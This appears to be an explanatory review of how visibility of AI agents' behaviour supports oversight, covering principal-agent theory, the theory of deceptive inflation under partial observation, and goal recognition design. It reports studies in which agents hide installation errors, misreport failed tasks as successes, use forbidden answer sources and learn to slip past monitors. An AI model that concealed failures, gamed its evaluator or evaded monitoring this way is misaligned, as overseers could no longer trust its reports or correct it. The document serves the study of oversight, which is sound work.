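# Visibility of AI agents' behaviour as a design principle for oversight

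## What visibility means and why it might help oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running code, sending messages, buying things or moving a robot. Its overseer is the person, organisation or program responsible for checking and correcting it. Visibility is how much the overseer can find out about the agent's activity and its effects. Developers can run an agent in settings where its overseer sees nearly everything it does, or where much of its activity goes unseen. Many people who work on AI safety and regulation think greater visibility makes an agent's learned behaviour safer and easier to audit using records and tests.

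### Agents and how they learn

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has agency to the extent that it acts directly in the world and pursues long-term goals with little human intervention or instruction on how to proceed. A language model with a web browser and a credit card has more agency than an image classifier, which has very little.

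Suppose someone asks such an agent to book a train and a hotel for a weekend in York. The agent's policy is the learned mapping from what it observes to what it does, such as clicking on the 9:15 when it sees a page of trains. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, here from the first search to the confirmation email. In reinforcement learning, the training process scores the agent's behaviour and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. It might award a point for every booking that goes through within budget. In learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's judgements, such as which of two finished bookings is better. The chain of thought is the text a language model writes while reasoning, before it acts or answers, such as "the 9:15 is cheaper but means a change at Leeds".

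*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) represents an agent as a policy π_θ, where θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Anyone who has the model can read those numbers, but it is very hard to work out what behaviour they produce. Visibility matters so much here because an overseer who cannot work this out has to judge the policy largely from what the agent does.

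### What an overseer can see

Chan and colleagues define visibility as "information about where, why, how, and by whom AI agents are used". This is broader than being able to watch one agent at work. A regulator who knows only that banks use ten thousand agents to approve loans has some visibility in this sense, even though the regulator can't see any individual loan.

The "why" in that definition refers to people's purposes in using an agent. Chan and colleagues assign the question of why a system produced a particular output to explainability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, makes a similar division: transparency can show what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why. The labels don't quite match, but both schemes distinguish a record of events from an understanding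 of the mechanism. A complete video of the York booking would show the agent choosing a hotel by the ring road, but not whether it did so because of price, a misread map or an instruction hidden in the hotel's web page.

"What happened" covers three things. The first is the state of the environment, including whether the hotel holds a reservation and how much money remains on the card. The second is the agent's actions and messages, meaning its searches, clicks and email to the hotel. The third is the agent's reasoning, for which the chain of thought is the usual stand-in.

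An observer can easily see an agent's actions without learning their results or the reasons for them. An agent can send a correct booking request and report success, yet leave the traveller without a room because the hotel's website timed out. Only someone who checks with the hotel will find out. Two agents can also make identical clicks for different reasons, and one of them may click differently next time.

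Reasoning is the hardest of the three to observe. Rauba and colleagues point out that whoever delegates a task usually doesn't see the agent's reasoning, and that an agent's explanation of a decision is typically composed afterwards. They expect this problem to worsen if models come to reason in internal numerical states instead of words. When a chain of thought is available, its text is visible, but whether that text explains the action is again a question of explainability.

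What is visible also depends on who is looking. The deployer, the company that runs an agent and serves it to users, can by default see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, though it may choose not to store this, to protect users' privacy. The provider of a tool sees only the requests to its own service, so the hotel sees only one booking. The user may see less than either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that even software practitioners feel short of information. Six of its interviewees did not consider AI agents transparent, while four did and three gave a qualified yes. In its survey, 47.7% of respondents wanted greater transparency about the agent's activity. Interviewees asked for a record of what the agent had done and, separately, for more control over what it may do.

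### Four claims

Why should any of this make an agent safer? The usual case for visibility runs together four claims, which can hold or fail independently.

**Visibility lets overseers detect bad behaviour**, such as an agent ignoring an instruction or exceeding its mandate. This is the most modest claim for visibility and the hardest to dispute. NIST notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is. Some bad behaviour, though, will not show up in any single trajectory. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates, makes the hiring decision and then analyses how the recruits perform. Each decision might look defensible, and a bias might become apparent only to someone who compares many decisions, perhaps across many companies and over years.

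**Visibility lets training correct bad behaviour.** Detecting a bad booking might stop that booking, but correcting the behaviour changes how the agent makes later ones. The overseer finds the behaviour, the training process scores it low, and the agent learns to do it less. The scoring can go wrong if, for example, the overseer sees only confirmation emails and so rewards the agent for getting one, however it did so.

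Visibility can deter misbehaviour if the agent's policy responds to signs of observation. Detection doesn't require such a response, so a hidden camera in a shop can catch thieves without deterring them. A dummy camera can deter thieves even though it records nothing. An agent that behaves well only under observation will behave worse elsewhere, so the record of its observed behaviour will make it look better behaved than it is.

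**Visibility lets people assign responsibility afterwards.** If an agent has an identifier and a log of its actions, investigators can trace a harm to the agent and from there to its user, developer or deployer. Accountability also has a broader purpose, which *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes as learning and better behaviour in future. But identifying the people behind an agent does not always help, because, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes, they may be dead, penniless, hard to find or in another jurisdiction. It argues that the law will sometimes need to hold agents themselves accountable. This requires identifying agents with stable, coherent goals, which is much harder than keeping a log.

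### Employees, managers and officials

People have long delegated work to others, and they usually monitor how it is done. Employers supervise staff and review their performance. Shareholders monitor company managers through financial audits, meetings and reports, and citizens monitor officials through records of decisions, freedom of information requests and public reports. Chan and colleagues offer all three as precedents. Chan's blog post *Visibility into AI Agents*, which summarises the paper of the same name, compares an advanced agent to a highly autonomous employee who receives a high-level goal and only occasionally reports back.

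Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent who knows things the principal doesn't. The principal may be unable to see what the agent does (hidden action, as when an employee slacks off) or what the agent is like or knows (hidden information, as when a seller knows that a used car is faulty).

Rauba and colleagues illustrate hidden action with a gold mine. A good find brings the owner $2,000 and a poor one $500. A miner who works hard makes the good find with probability 2/3, and a miner who shirks with probability 1/3. The owner cannot see effort. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing by working hard and so shirks. The owner offers the lowest possible wage, zero, and the expected profit is 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000. If the owner instead promises $100 for a good find, then with the paper's numbers the miner works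 hard, and the expected profit rises to 2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500 ≈ $1,433.

Hard work brings in $1,500 on average before wages, so even a free and perfect view of the miner could add at most another $67. The owner in this toy case barely needs visibility, because the gold is easy to count and the miner wants money. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same theory to language models and accordingly lists monitoring and incentives as separate remedies.

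Judging an agent by its results and motivating it with rewards and penalties may not work with a trained system. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives the fullest account of why. Kolt is a legal scholar and one of Chan's co-authors, so this is a friendly critic. Some results are hard to judge, such as whether an agent made sound business decisions for an online shop. Bonuses, fines, prison and disgrace work on people because people care about money, freedom and reputation, but an AI agent does not care about these by default. Developers could perhaps build an agent that did, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency tries to solve. Kolt also argues that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motive, and the threat of discovery won't help an agent that doesn't know the answer.

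Rauba and colleagues think the comparison between AI agents and humans has grown stronger, and cite experiments in which language models pursued covert goals or deceived their overseers. These results are evidence that incompetence isn't the only problem, and they make monitoring more valuable. But they don't show that an agent would respond to a bonus or a reprimand as an employee would.

Speed and scale also weaken the analogy. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that people can effectively oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and interact with one another. It adds that oversight, where still possible, may take so much effort that it defeats the purpose of delegating.

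AI agents are in some ways easier to oversee than human employees. Kolt notes that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail, can often read their intermediate reasoning, and can run experiments that would be impossible with employees. In one such experiment, researchers deliberately built deceptive agents to test whether various safeguards worked. A developer who dislikes what the record shows can also change the agent's policy directly by retraining it, which no employer can do to an employee. The case for visibility therefore probably rests more on correction and less on deterrence for trained systems than it does for people.

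### What has to go right

In the human precedents, people have the power to act on what they learn. Shareholders who read a damning audit can, in some cases, dismiss the managers, and voters can remove a government. Visibility helps only if the relevant event is recorded, the record is true, someone can interpret it, and someone acts on it.

In a hypothetical case, an agent that pays a small firm's bills sends £8,000 to a fraudster who has emailed it new bank details for a regular supplier.

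The firm may log payments but not incoming mail. The log would then show a payment under the supplier's name for the usual amount, but not the one event that mattered, the change of bank details.

A log that covers everything can still be false if the agent writes its own entries. For example, the agent might enter "details confirmed by phone" when it phoned nobody. A tamper-evident record, which makes later alteration detectable, would not expose this, because the entry was false from the start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for records that authorised parties can verify as well as reconstruct, a distinction that matters in cases like this.

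Even a complete and accurate log may not help its reader find an error. The firm's bookkeeper may face 30,000 lines and not know which account number is wrong. Kolt observes that people often delegate work because they lack the skill to do it, and that the same lack of skill makes the work hard for them to check.

Finally, the bookkeeper may spot the fraud on a Friday evening but have no authority to freeze the account until Monday. The delay hardly matters for assigning responsibility, which a court can do years later, but it may make the money impossible to recover. Chan therefore expects real-time monitoring to work best where a person or program can assess a warning quickly, as with a clear breach of a rule. Chan and colleagues add that people harmed by an agent may understand its activities thoroughly and still lack the power to intervene.

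Real overseers fail in less dramatic ways, such as not checking what is visible to them. The Singapore report describes approval fatigue, in which users who face a stream of confirmation prompts get into the habit of approving them without scrutiny. Other overseers choose not to look. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, describes a participant who set up an email channel partly so that she would not have to read her agent's letters. Another participant rarely interfered with her agent's diaries, out of something like respect for its privacy, but stepped in as soon as it disclosed her occupation on a public forum.

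Because all four conditions must hold, modest weaknesses add up. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, a bad act would get a response only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. In practice, failures probably tend to occur together, which would raise that figure, though never above 90%. For example, an agent that works around the log may also write misleading entries in it, and a bookkeeper who has cleared five hundred false alarms is less likely to read the next alarm carefully and less likely to act on it.

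## What training rewards when the evaluator sees only part

Training can reinforce bad behaviour if the overseer scoring an agent sees only part of what it does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens in learning from human feedback, using a model small enough to follow by hand.

### When the evaluator sees everything

In the standard set-up, a person chooses one trajectory from each pair, and a program infers from these choices how much the person values each trajectory.

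The value of a whole trajectory s is its return, G(s). This is the sum of the rewards R for the states the agent passes through, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later states count for less:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

In the model, the person usually chooses the trajectory they value more, but sometimes errs. The probability of choosing s over another trajectory s′ is σ(β[G(s) − G(s′)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and β measures how consistently the person chooses. Someone who values two trajectories equally picks each half the time. With β = 1, the person picks a trajectory worth one point more about 73% of the time.

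The program can also work backwards from win rates to returns. If one trajectory wins 73% of the time, its return must be one point higher than the other's. With enough comparisons, the program can recover every difference in return, and so the return itself up to an added constant. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's return doesn't change which is best. Comparisons from an idealised evaluator who sees everything therefore provide enough information for training to find the best policy.

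### Apparent return

Now suppose the evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log, while the agent still sees the full state. The evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is a probability for each trajectory s′ that might lie behind the log. The evaluator then judges the log by the average return of those trajectories. This average is the apparent return:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′

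A program that assumes the evaluator saw everything will infer the apparent return, G_obs, and treat it as the true return, G. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs under a policy π, instead of J(π), the average of G.

The evaluator can err in either direction on a given trajectory:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

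Lang and colleagues average these errors over a policy's trajectories to define two failures relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower. An overjustifying agent corrects the evaluator's unduly low opinion of it, but does worse at the task as a result.

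Neither definition requires intent to mislead. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, uses a narrower definition that covers only misrepresentation in pursuit of the agent's objectives.

The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It also assumes that the truly best policy π* does not maximise apparent return, and that a policy π_obs which does maximise apparent return is not truly best. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*. The reason is short. The definitions imply that

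J_obs(π) = J(π) + average E⁺ − average E⁻

Since π_obs has a higher apparent return than π* but a lower true return, it must have more overestimation or less underestimation.

The theorem doesn't show how often the best policy and the best-looking policy differ. It also rests on idealisations, including unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who holds beliefs about entire trajectories. Lang and colleagues call their model of the evaluator optimistic and expect the problem to be at least as bad in practice. But the model also assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed as the agent's policy changes, which makes the problem look worse. If the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true average returns would be equal and the problem would disappear. Real evaluators presumably fall somewhere in between, since a user who has been misled by three blank logs will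 be more suspicious of the fourth.

### An installation that isn't worth attempting

Suppose an agent can try to install some software. A successful installation is worth 5, a failed one −5 and no attempt 0. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.4. Success always leaves a line in the log, but the agent can suppress error messages, so a hidden failure leaves the same blank log as no attempt.

When the evaluator finds a blank log, it assigns probability 0.8 to "no attempt" and 0.2 to "hidden failure". It therefore values a blank log at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

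| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no attempt | 0 | −1 |
| Attempts, and logs any error | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1 | −1 |
| Attempts, and hides any error | −1 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−1) = 1.4 |

The agent should leave the software alone, but training will teach it to attempt the installation and hide the errors. Hiding them is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overrates each hidden failure by 4 points, or 2.4 points on average across all attempts. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the evaluator underrates an agent that makes no attempt by 1 point, and the hiding agent removes that error but has a true score 1 point lower.

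A more suspicious evaluator doesn't help here. If the evaluator assumes every blank log hides a failure, hiding errors looks worth −1 and making no attempt looks worth −5. This is because the evaluator penalises an agent every time it rightly makes no attempt, but penalises an agent that hides errors only when it fails. Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for their own version: where an attempt might succeed but isn't worthwhile, training doesn't lead to the right policy, however suspicious the evaluator is.

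Full visibility fixes the problem because the evaluator can then tell a hidden failure from no attempt. Both ways of attempting look worth −1 and making no attempt looks worth 0, so training favours making no attempt.

The evaluator can get this result without seeing everything. One log line recording every attempt would be enough if the agent couldn't suppress it, because a blank log would then mean that the agent had made no attempt. In this model, the evaluator makes mistakes only when trajectories of different value look the same. A designer should therefore identify which differences matter and make those visible, which may take much less than recording everything.

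### The cost of proving it

In Lang and colleagues' own version of this example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for programming Nvidia's chips. The agent can send error messages to /dev/null, which discards them on Unix systems. The evaluator dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure carries an extra penalty r. When the installation is worth attempting, the theory predicts that training will teach the agent to hide errors if the evaluator, seeing a blank log, thinks the probability of a hidden failure is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, that probability would have to be above 83% to prevent this.

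Suspicion above that threshold causes a different mistake when the installation isn't worth attempting. The agent attempts it openly, although the attempt will probably fail, because doing nothing would look like hiding a failure.

In the other example, an agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default only errors are logged, so an empty log may mean success. The agent can switch on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but produces a long log that the evaluator dislikes. If the installation has an even chance of success and the long log carries a penalty of 1, a quiet installation is truly worth 2 points on average, a verbose one 1.5 and skipping NumPy 0.

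If the evaluator believes that silence means success only 10% of the time, the verbose installation looks best, at 1.5, compared with 0.5 for skipping and −0.25 for the quiet installation, which is actually best. The agent therefore fills the log with needless detail. If the evaluator believes that silence means success 90% of the time, skipping looks worth 4.5, and the agent gets credit for an installation it never tried.

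Lang and colleagues compare the verbose agent to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work. The supervisor is well informed, but there is no time left to plan the next week. When an agent has to make its own behaviour visible, doing so takes effort away from the task, so an overseer who demands proof of everything may get less work from it.

The researchers tested both examples by simulation. They learned rewards from the choice probabilities of an artificial evaluator and then computed the best policy for those rewards. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, the results matched the predictions in all but four cases. The experiments involved no people or language models, and each environment had only a few states. The results confirm the algebra but provide little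 evidence about how often real training goes wrong in this way.

### When more feedback does not help

An obvious fix is to tell the learning program what the evaluator saw and how the evaluator interprets it. The program can then infer the true return from the apparent return. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had produced the wrong policy. It produced the right policy in three of them, but in the fourth the agent kept hiding errors.

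The paper's Theorem 5.2 describes the general cause of that failure. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, the program can determine the return function only up to a constant and an "ambiguity", written ker B ∩ im Γ. The set im Γ contains every return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The set ker B contains every function that averages to zero, under the evaluator's belief, for each possible observation. Adding a function that belongs to both sets changes the values of trajectories without changing any of the evaluator's choices.

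A successful CUDA installation, for instance, leaves the same log whether or not the agent had chosen to suppress errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of these two cases. If the evaluator considers them equally likely and each is truly worth 10, the feedback cannot rule out values of 1,000 with suppression and −980 without it. An agent trained on those values would always suppress errors. The researchers attribute one of their three successes to luck because the feedback was ambiguous there too.

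Some cases, including the NumPy example, have no such ambiguity, so a small mistake about the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred return. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, which differ from person to person. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses this problem and notes that its guarantee fails when the assumed model of beliefs doesn't cover the real one, as in ordinary learning from human feedback. Showing evaluators more will often be easier than modelling what they believe about the parts they can't see.

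### The hand in front of the object

Researchers encountered this problem with simulated robots years before Lang and colleagues set out the theory. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes work with DeepMind in which a person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal. This could work very well. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took the person less than an hour.

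Another robot, trained to grasp objects, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. A flat image loses depth, so a hand around an object can look much like a hand in front of one. The robot could learn this without any concept of a camera or a viewer, as long as the evaluators approved clips in which its hand happened to line up with the object.

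The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. The lines changed what evaluators could see, and OpenAI mentions no change to the robot or the learning algorithm. It gives no figures for how often the robot only appeared to grasp the object before or after the fix, so the case shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is.

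### Agents that report to a user

Users of language-model agents often read the final report without checking the trajectory behind it, which is the situation the theory warns about. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models from that period on 200 tasks in this situation. They sabotaged the environment, for instance by disabling the file-reading tool or requesting a document that didn't exist. They counted an agent as deceptive when its report made the task look more successful than the trajectory showed, which is essentially overestimation error. An agent that admitted to guessing counted as honest.

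Kimi-k2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of cases when it couldn't open the file it needed. GPT-4.1, the best performer, failed to report it in 27.5%. When the researchers left a readable file with a similar name nearby, GLM-4.5 used it without telling the user in 90% of cases. Some agents invented a document, saved it and presented it as the download. Changing the prompt to discourage these behaviours had a limited effect.

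These results show that the behaviour is common in the models tested, but not that training on partial observations caused it. The tasks often required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, and Guo and colleagues found that strict formats made concealment more frequent. If the list has no option for reporting that a file couldn't be opened, an agent may choose one of the other answers.

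Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a closer test in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* because they measured behaviour before and after training. Their agents were three small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one environment, the agents answered questions by searching, but could also consult a forbidden source of correct answers. The reward depended only on the outcome. Each model used the forbidden source less than 1% of the time before training and at least 99.7% of the time afterwards.

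This is roughly what the theory predicts, although the researchers had made a very convenient shortcut available to the agents. The agents also broke the rule far more often than they covered it up, passing off forbidden answers as ordinary search results in 5% to 15% of cases. The pattern did not hold on a role-playing task in which agents could confess or conceal a mistake or a hidden aim. The paper's table shows that deception on this task ranged from 31% to 93% after training, and for two of the three models it was lower than before. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all tasks.

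*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests how a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The researchers took an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run. They made some copies of each version believe that the grader rewarded finished tasks while the organisation's leaders wanted honesty, and made other copies believe the reverse. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap was much larger for the late version, which broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test of whether the model would falsify logs gave a similar pattern. In this model at least, more training seems to have tied honesty more closely to whatever the grader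 would reward, which helps when the grader can recognise dishonesty but is a problem when it can't.

### Seeing everything and still misjudging it

An evaluator who sees the whole trajectory can still misjudge it, because people can get the answer wrong even with all the evidence in front of them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show training exploiting this weakness. The models either answered questions about a long passage and argued for their answers, or wrote short programs. Paid evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

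Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points while barely improving correctness. Evaluators accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training. For wrong answers to questions, the share accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one scoring method and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

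In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that although human evaluators judged the results, an automated scorer that could not check the answers to the questions supplied the rewards during training. The scorer received the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. The model received such a short extract of the passage that 86% to 88% of questions were unanswerable from it. For programs, Wen and colleagues state openly that the scorer checked only the two easiest tests for each problem.

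The scorer used to train the models saw only part of their behaviour, so the study is weaker evidence about evaluators who see everything than it looks. The experiment is closer to the situation that Lang and colleagues describe.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with the full passage, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where it had previously stayed around 50%. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved on guessing, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas in the original set-up it had. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but probably not all of the original result. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges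 in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking arguments.

The dispute does not affect one finding, which concerns the evaluators rather than the training. Even before the disputed training, people with the whole passage in front of them misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers, while random guessing would have misjudged 50%. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, which is too long to read carefully in three minutes. A page the evaluator has no time to read affects a judgement in much the same way as a missing page, except that more time, or a program that finds the relevant paragraph, can help with the unread page.

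Even an attentive evaluator may not be able to foresee the consequences of an agent's behaviour. *RLHS* (2025) calls this problem human misprediction and distinguishes it from partial observability. Someone who asks an agent which laptop to buy can read every word of its advice and rate it highly, then find a month later that the laptop can't run the software they need. A complete record of the conversation wouldn't have helped, because the failure happened after the rating.

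Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that visibility alone isn't enough. They varied the monitor's skill while keeping what it could see the same. Their monitor reads the whole trajectory, identifies any deception, quotes the evidence and explains how the quotation supports the accusation. A separate program checks that the quotation is genuine, and a language model judges whether it supports the accusation. If the accusation stands, the agent loses reward and the monitor gains it, so the monitor keeps learning as the agent's behaviour changes.

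With this arrangement, use of the forbidden answers fell to 0.0% for all three agents. With an untrained monitor that had the same full view, the rates were 25%, 48% and 97%. The monitor's general ability mattered less than its training for this task, since a trained 3-billion-parameter monitor also kept an 8-billion-parameter agent at 0.0%.

The models were small and the tasks artificial, so it is unclear how far the result applies to larger models. Under a fixed monitor, violations first declined and then rose sharply, because as soon as one deceptive output got past the monitor, training reinforced it. Penalising the violations a monitor detects can therefore teach an agent to produce ones that escape detection. The same risk arises when training puts pressure on an agent's chain of thought.

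## Designing environments in which actions reveal goals

An overseer can see every action an agent takes and still not know its goal. In Lang and colleagues' examples, trajectories looked alike because the log left something out. But agents with different goals can also take exactly the same actions for a while, and then an overseer can't tell them apart even with a perfect log. One remedy is to change the environment so that their actions differ early on.

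*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced the idea of designing environments so that agents' actions reveal their goals sooner. Goal recognition means inferring an agent's goal from what it has done so far. In goal recognition design, before any agent acts, a designer measures how long agents could act in an environment before their goals become clear, then changes the environment to shorten that time. The paper's main example is recognising early whether an airport passenger is heading for a domestic or an international flight.

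### Worst-case distinctiveness

Suppose the terminal is a grid. A passenger enters at (0,0) and can move one square at a time up, down, left or right. The domestic gates are at (−2,4) and the international gates at (2,4). Every shortest route takes six steps, four up and two sideways, in any order. If a passenger walks up four squares before turning, those four moves fit either destination.

Keren and colleagues call the length of this ambiguous stretch the worst-case distinctiveness, or wcd. Let Π*(G) be the set of cheapest plans for reaching goal G. A path π is non-distinctive if some plan in Π*(G′) and some plan in Π*(G″) both begin with π, where G′ and G″ are different goals. Then

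wcd = the largest |π| among all non-distinctive paths π

where |π| is the number of actions in the path. In this grid the wcd is 4.

If a barrier in front of the entrance blocks the first upward move, passengers must step left or right. No shortest route to the international gates begins with a step left, so the first step reveals the goal and the wcd falls to 0. Both journeys still take six steps, but the barrier reduces the number of shortest routes to each destination from 15 to 5.

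The wcd can make an environment look worse than it usually is. If passengers chose at random among the 15 routes, they would take only 4/3 upward steps on average before turning. Security staff may still care about the worst case, because someone with something to hide could choose that route. An airport that only wants to help lost travellers might prefer the average.

To calculate the wcd, Keren and colleagues imagine two agents that start together and have different goals. A standard planning program finds the pair of routes with the smallest total length, after a small discount for each step the agents take together. The agents therefore stay together as long as they can without lengthening either route, and the number of steps they share is the wcd. The discount has to be small enough that neither agent takes a detour to get it. In the grid, any discount below 1/6 of a step is small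 enough, because six of them total less than one extra step. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result.

The search for improvements uses a similar shortcut, ignoring any action that is not on the pair of routes that produced the wcd, because removing it cannot lower the wcd. Keren and colleagues ran this search on 710 problems from four planning domains, allowing up to 30 minutes for each and rejecting any change that lengthened the shortest route to a goal. The search found an improvement in 47% of problems in one grid domain, 21% in another, 14% in a logistics domain and 9% in a block-stacking domain. Some searches ran out of time, so the true proportions may be higher.

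Sometimes no change to the layout can reveal people's goals sooner without lengthening someone's route. If the two sets of gates stood at (0,2) and (0,4), everyone heading for the far gates would pass the near ones, and any barrier that separated the routes would make someone walk further.

### Sensors, layout and information

A barrier changes which paths an agent can take, while a sensor changes how much of a path the observer sees. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) consider a terminal in which some squares have no sensor. These gaps raise the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) from 4 to 5, because a passenger can walk up four squares and then step right into a square without a sensor. With the barrier, the wcd is 1, since the first sideways step may go unseen. Adding a sensor to the right of the entrance then reduces it to 0.

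Imprecise sensors cause a similar problem. If a sensor reports only which zone a passenger is in, and the zone contains parts of the routes to both destinations, the observer may not be able to tell where the passenger is going until the passenger has almost reached the gate. A sensor that reports the exact square would help.

Sensors don't restrict the agent's choices, but they can't distinguish agents that actually move the same way. Covering the whole terminal with cameras would bring the wcd back to 4. Getting it to 0 requires changing the possible routes.

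Designers can also change what the agent knows. In *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents*, Keren, Xu and colleagues let the observer choose which facts to reveal to an agent that knows only part of its environment. For instance, an airport could signpost a side corridor that leads only to the international gates.

All of these changes require planning ahead. Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021), in *Active Goal Recognition Design*, describe a toddler who may be heading for either a sand pit or a slide. Her caregiver needs to intervene before she reaches the slide, but intervening will cause a tantrum if she only wants the sand pit. A wall between the two areas would make her choose early. If there is no wall, the caregiver can step into the middle of the path so that the child has to go left or right. The observer could also move to get a better view without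 altering the agent's path, as in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025).

### Making behaviour match expectations

People may know a robot's goal and still find its behaviour baffling. Researchers call behaviour explicable when it matches what the observer expects. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) redesign environments to make robots' behaviour more explicable.

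In their example, a robot waiter carries food from a kitchen to two booths. It can't pass between two of the tables, but the customers don't know that, so they wonder why it goes the long way round. The restaurant can build two barriers that make the gap look impassable. The robot then takes the same route as before, but now the customers expect it to. This redesign works entirely by correcting the customers' beliefs.

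Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan π_R by its distance δ from the closest plan the human expects:

IE(π_R) = the smallest δ(π_R, π_H) among the expected plans π_H

In the tests, the distance grows exponentially with the difference in cost between the two plans, as the human would calculate it. A route of the expected length has a distance of e⁰ = 1, one two steps longer has a distance of e² ≈ 7.4, and one four steps longer has a distance of e⁴ ≈ 55.

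Whether the barriers are worth building depends on how often the robot makes the journey. Over T repetitions, the program minimises

α × S × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + β × D + κ × T × c

Here S is the inexplicability score, D is the cost of the redesign, c is the cost of the robot's plan, and α, β and κ are weights the designer chooses. The factor γ is less than 1 because people get used to odd behaviour. With γ = 0.9, ten visits produce about 6.5 times as much surprise as one visit, and further visits can never raise the total above 10 times.

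The penalty for redesigning the environment, by contrast, applies only once. Suppose the long way round adds 50 points of surprise on the first visit and the two barriers together carry a penalty of 60. Building them for one visit isn't worthwhile, but over ten visits they prevent about 325 points of surprise. When Kulkarni and colleagues ran their own version, the program built no barriers for a single visit and both for ten.

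A redesign that makes the robot's job harder can stop being worthwhile when the task is repeated many times. In a delivery problem, the available changes made behaviour more predictable by requiring a driver to get out of the truck before anyone loaded or unloaded it. The program adopted such changes over short horizons but rejected them over 50 repetitions, because the surprise then counted about 10 times and the extra work counted 50 times.

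| Problem | Change in inexplicability | Change in robot's plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block stacking | −85% | +10% |
| Grid navigation | −59% | 0% |
| Truck deliveries | −29% | +8% |

These are average results for a single repetition. In the grid, the redesign only corrected the observer's belief that the robot could move diagonally, so the robot did no extra work. The observers were simulated, and the program had exact information about what they expected. A restaurant would have to find out what its customers expect, and they may not all expect the same thing.

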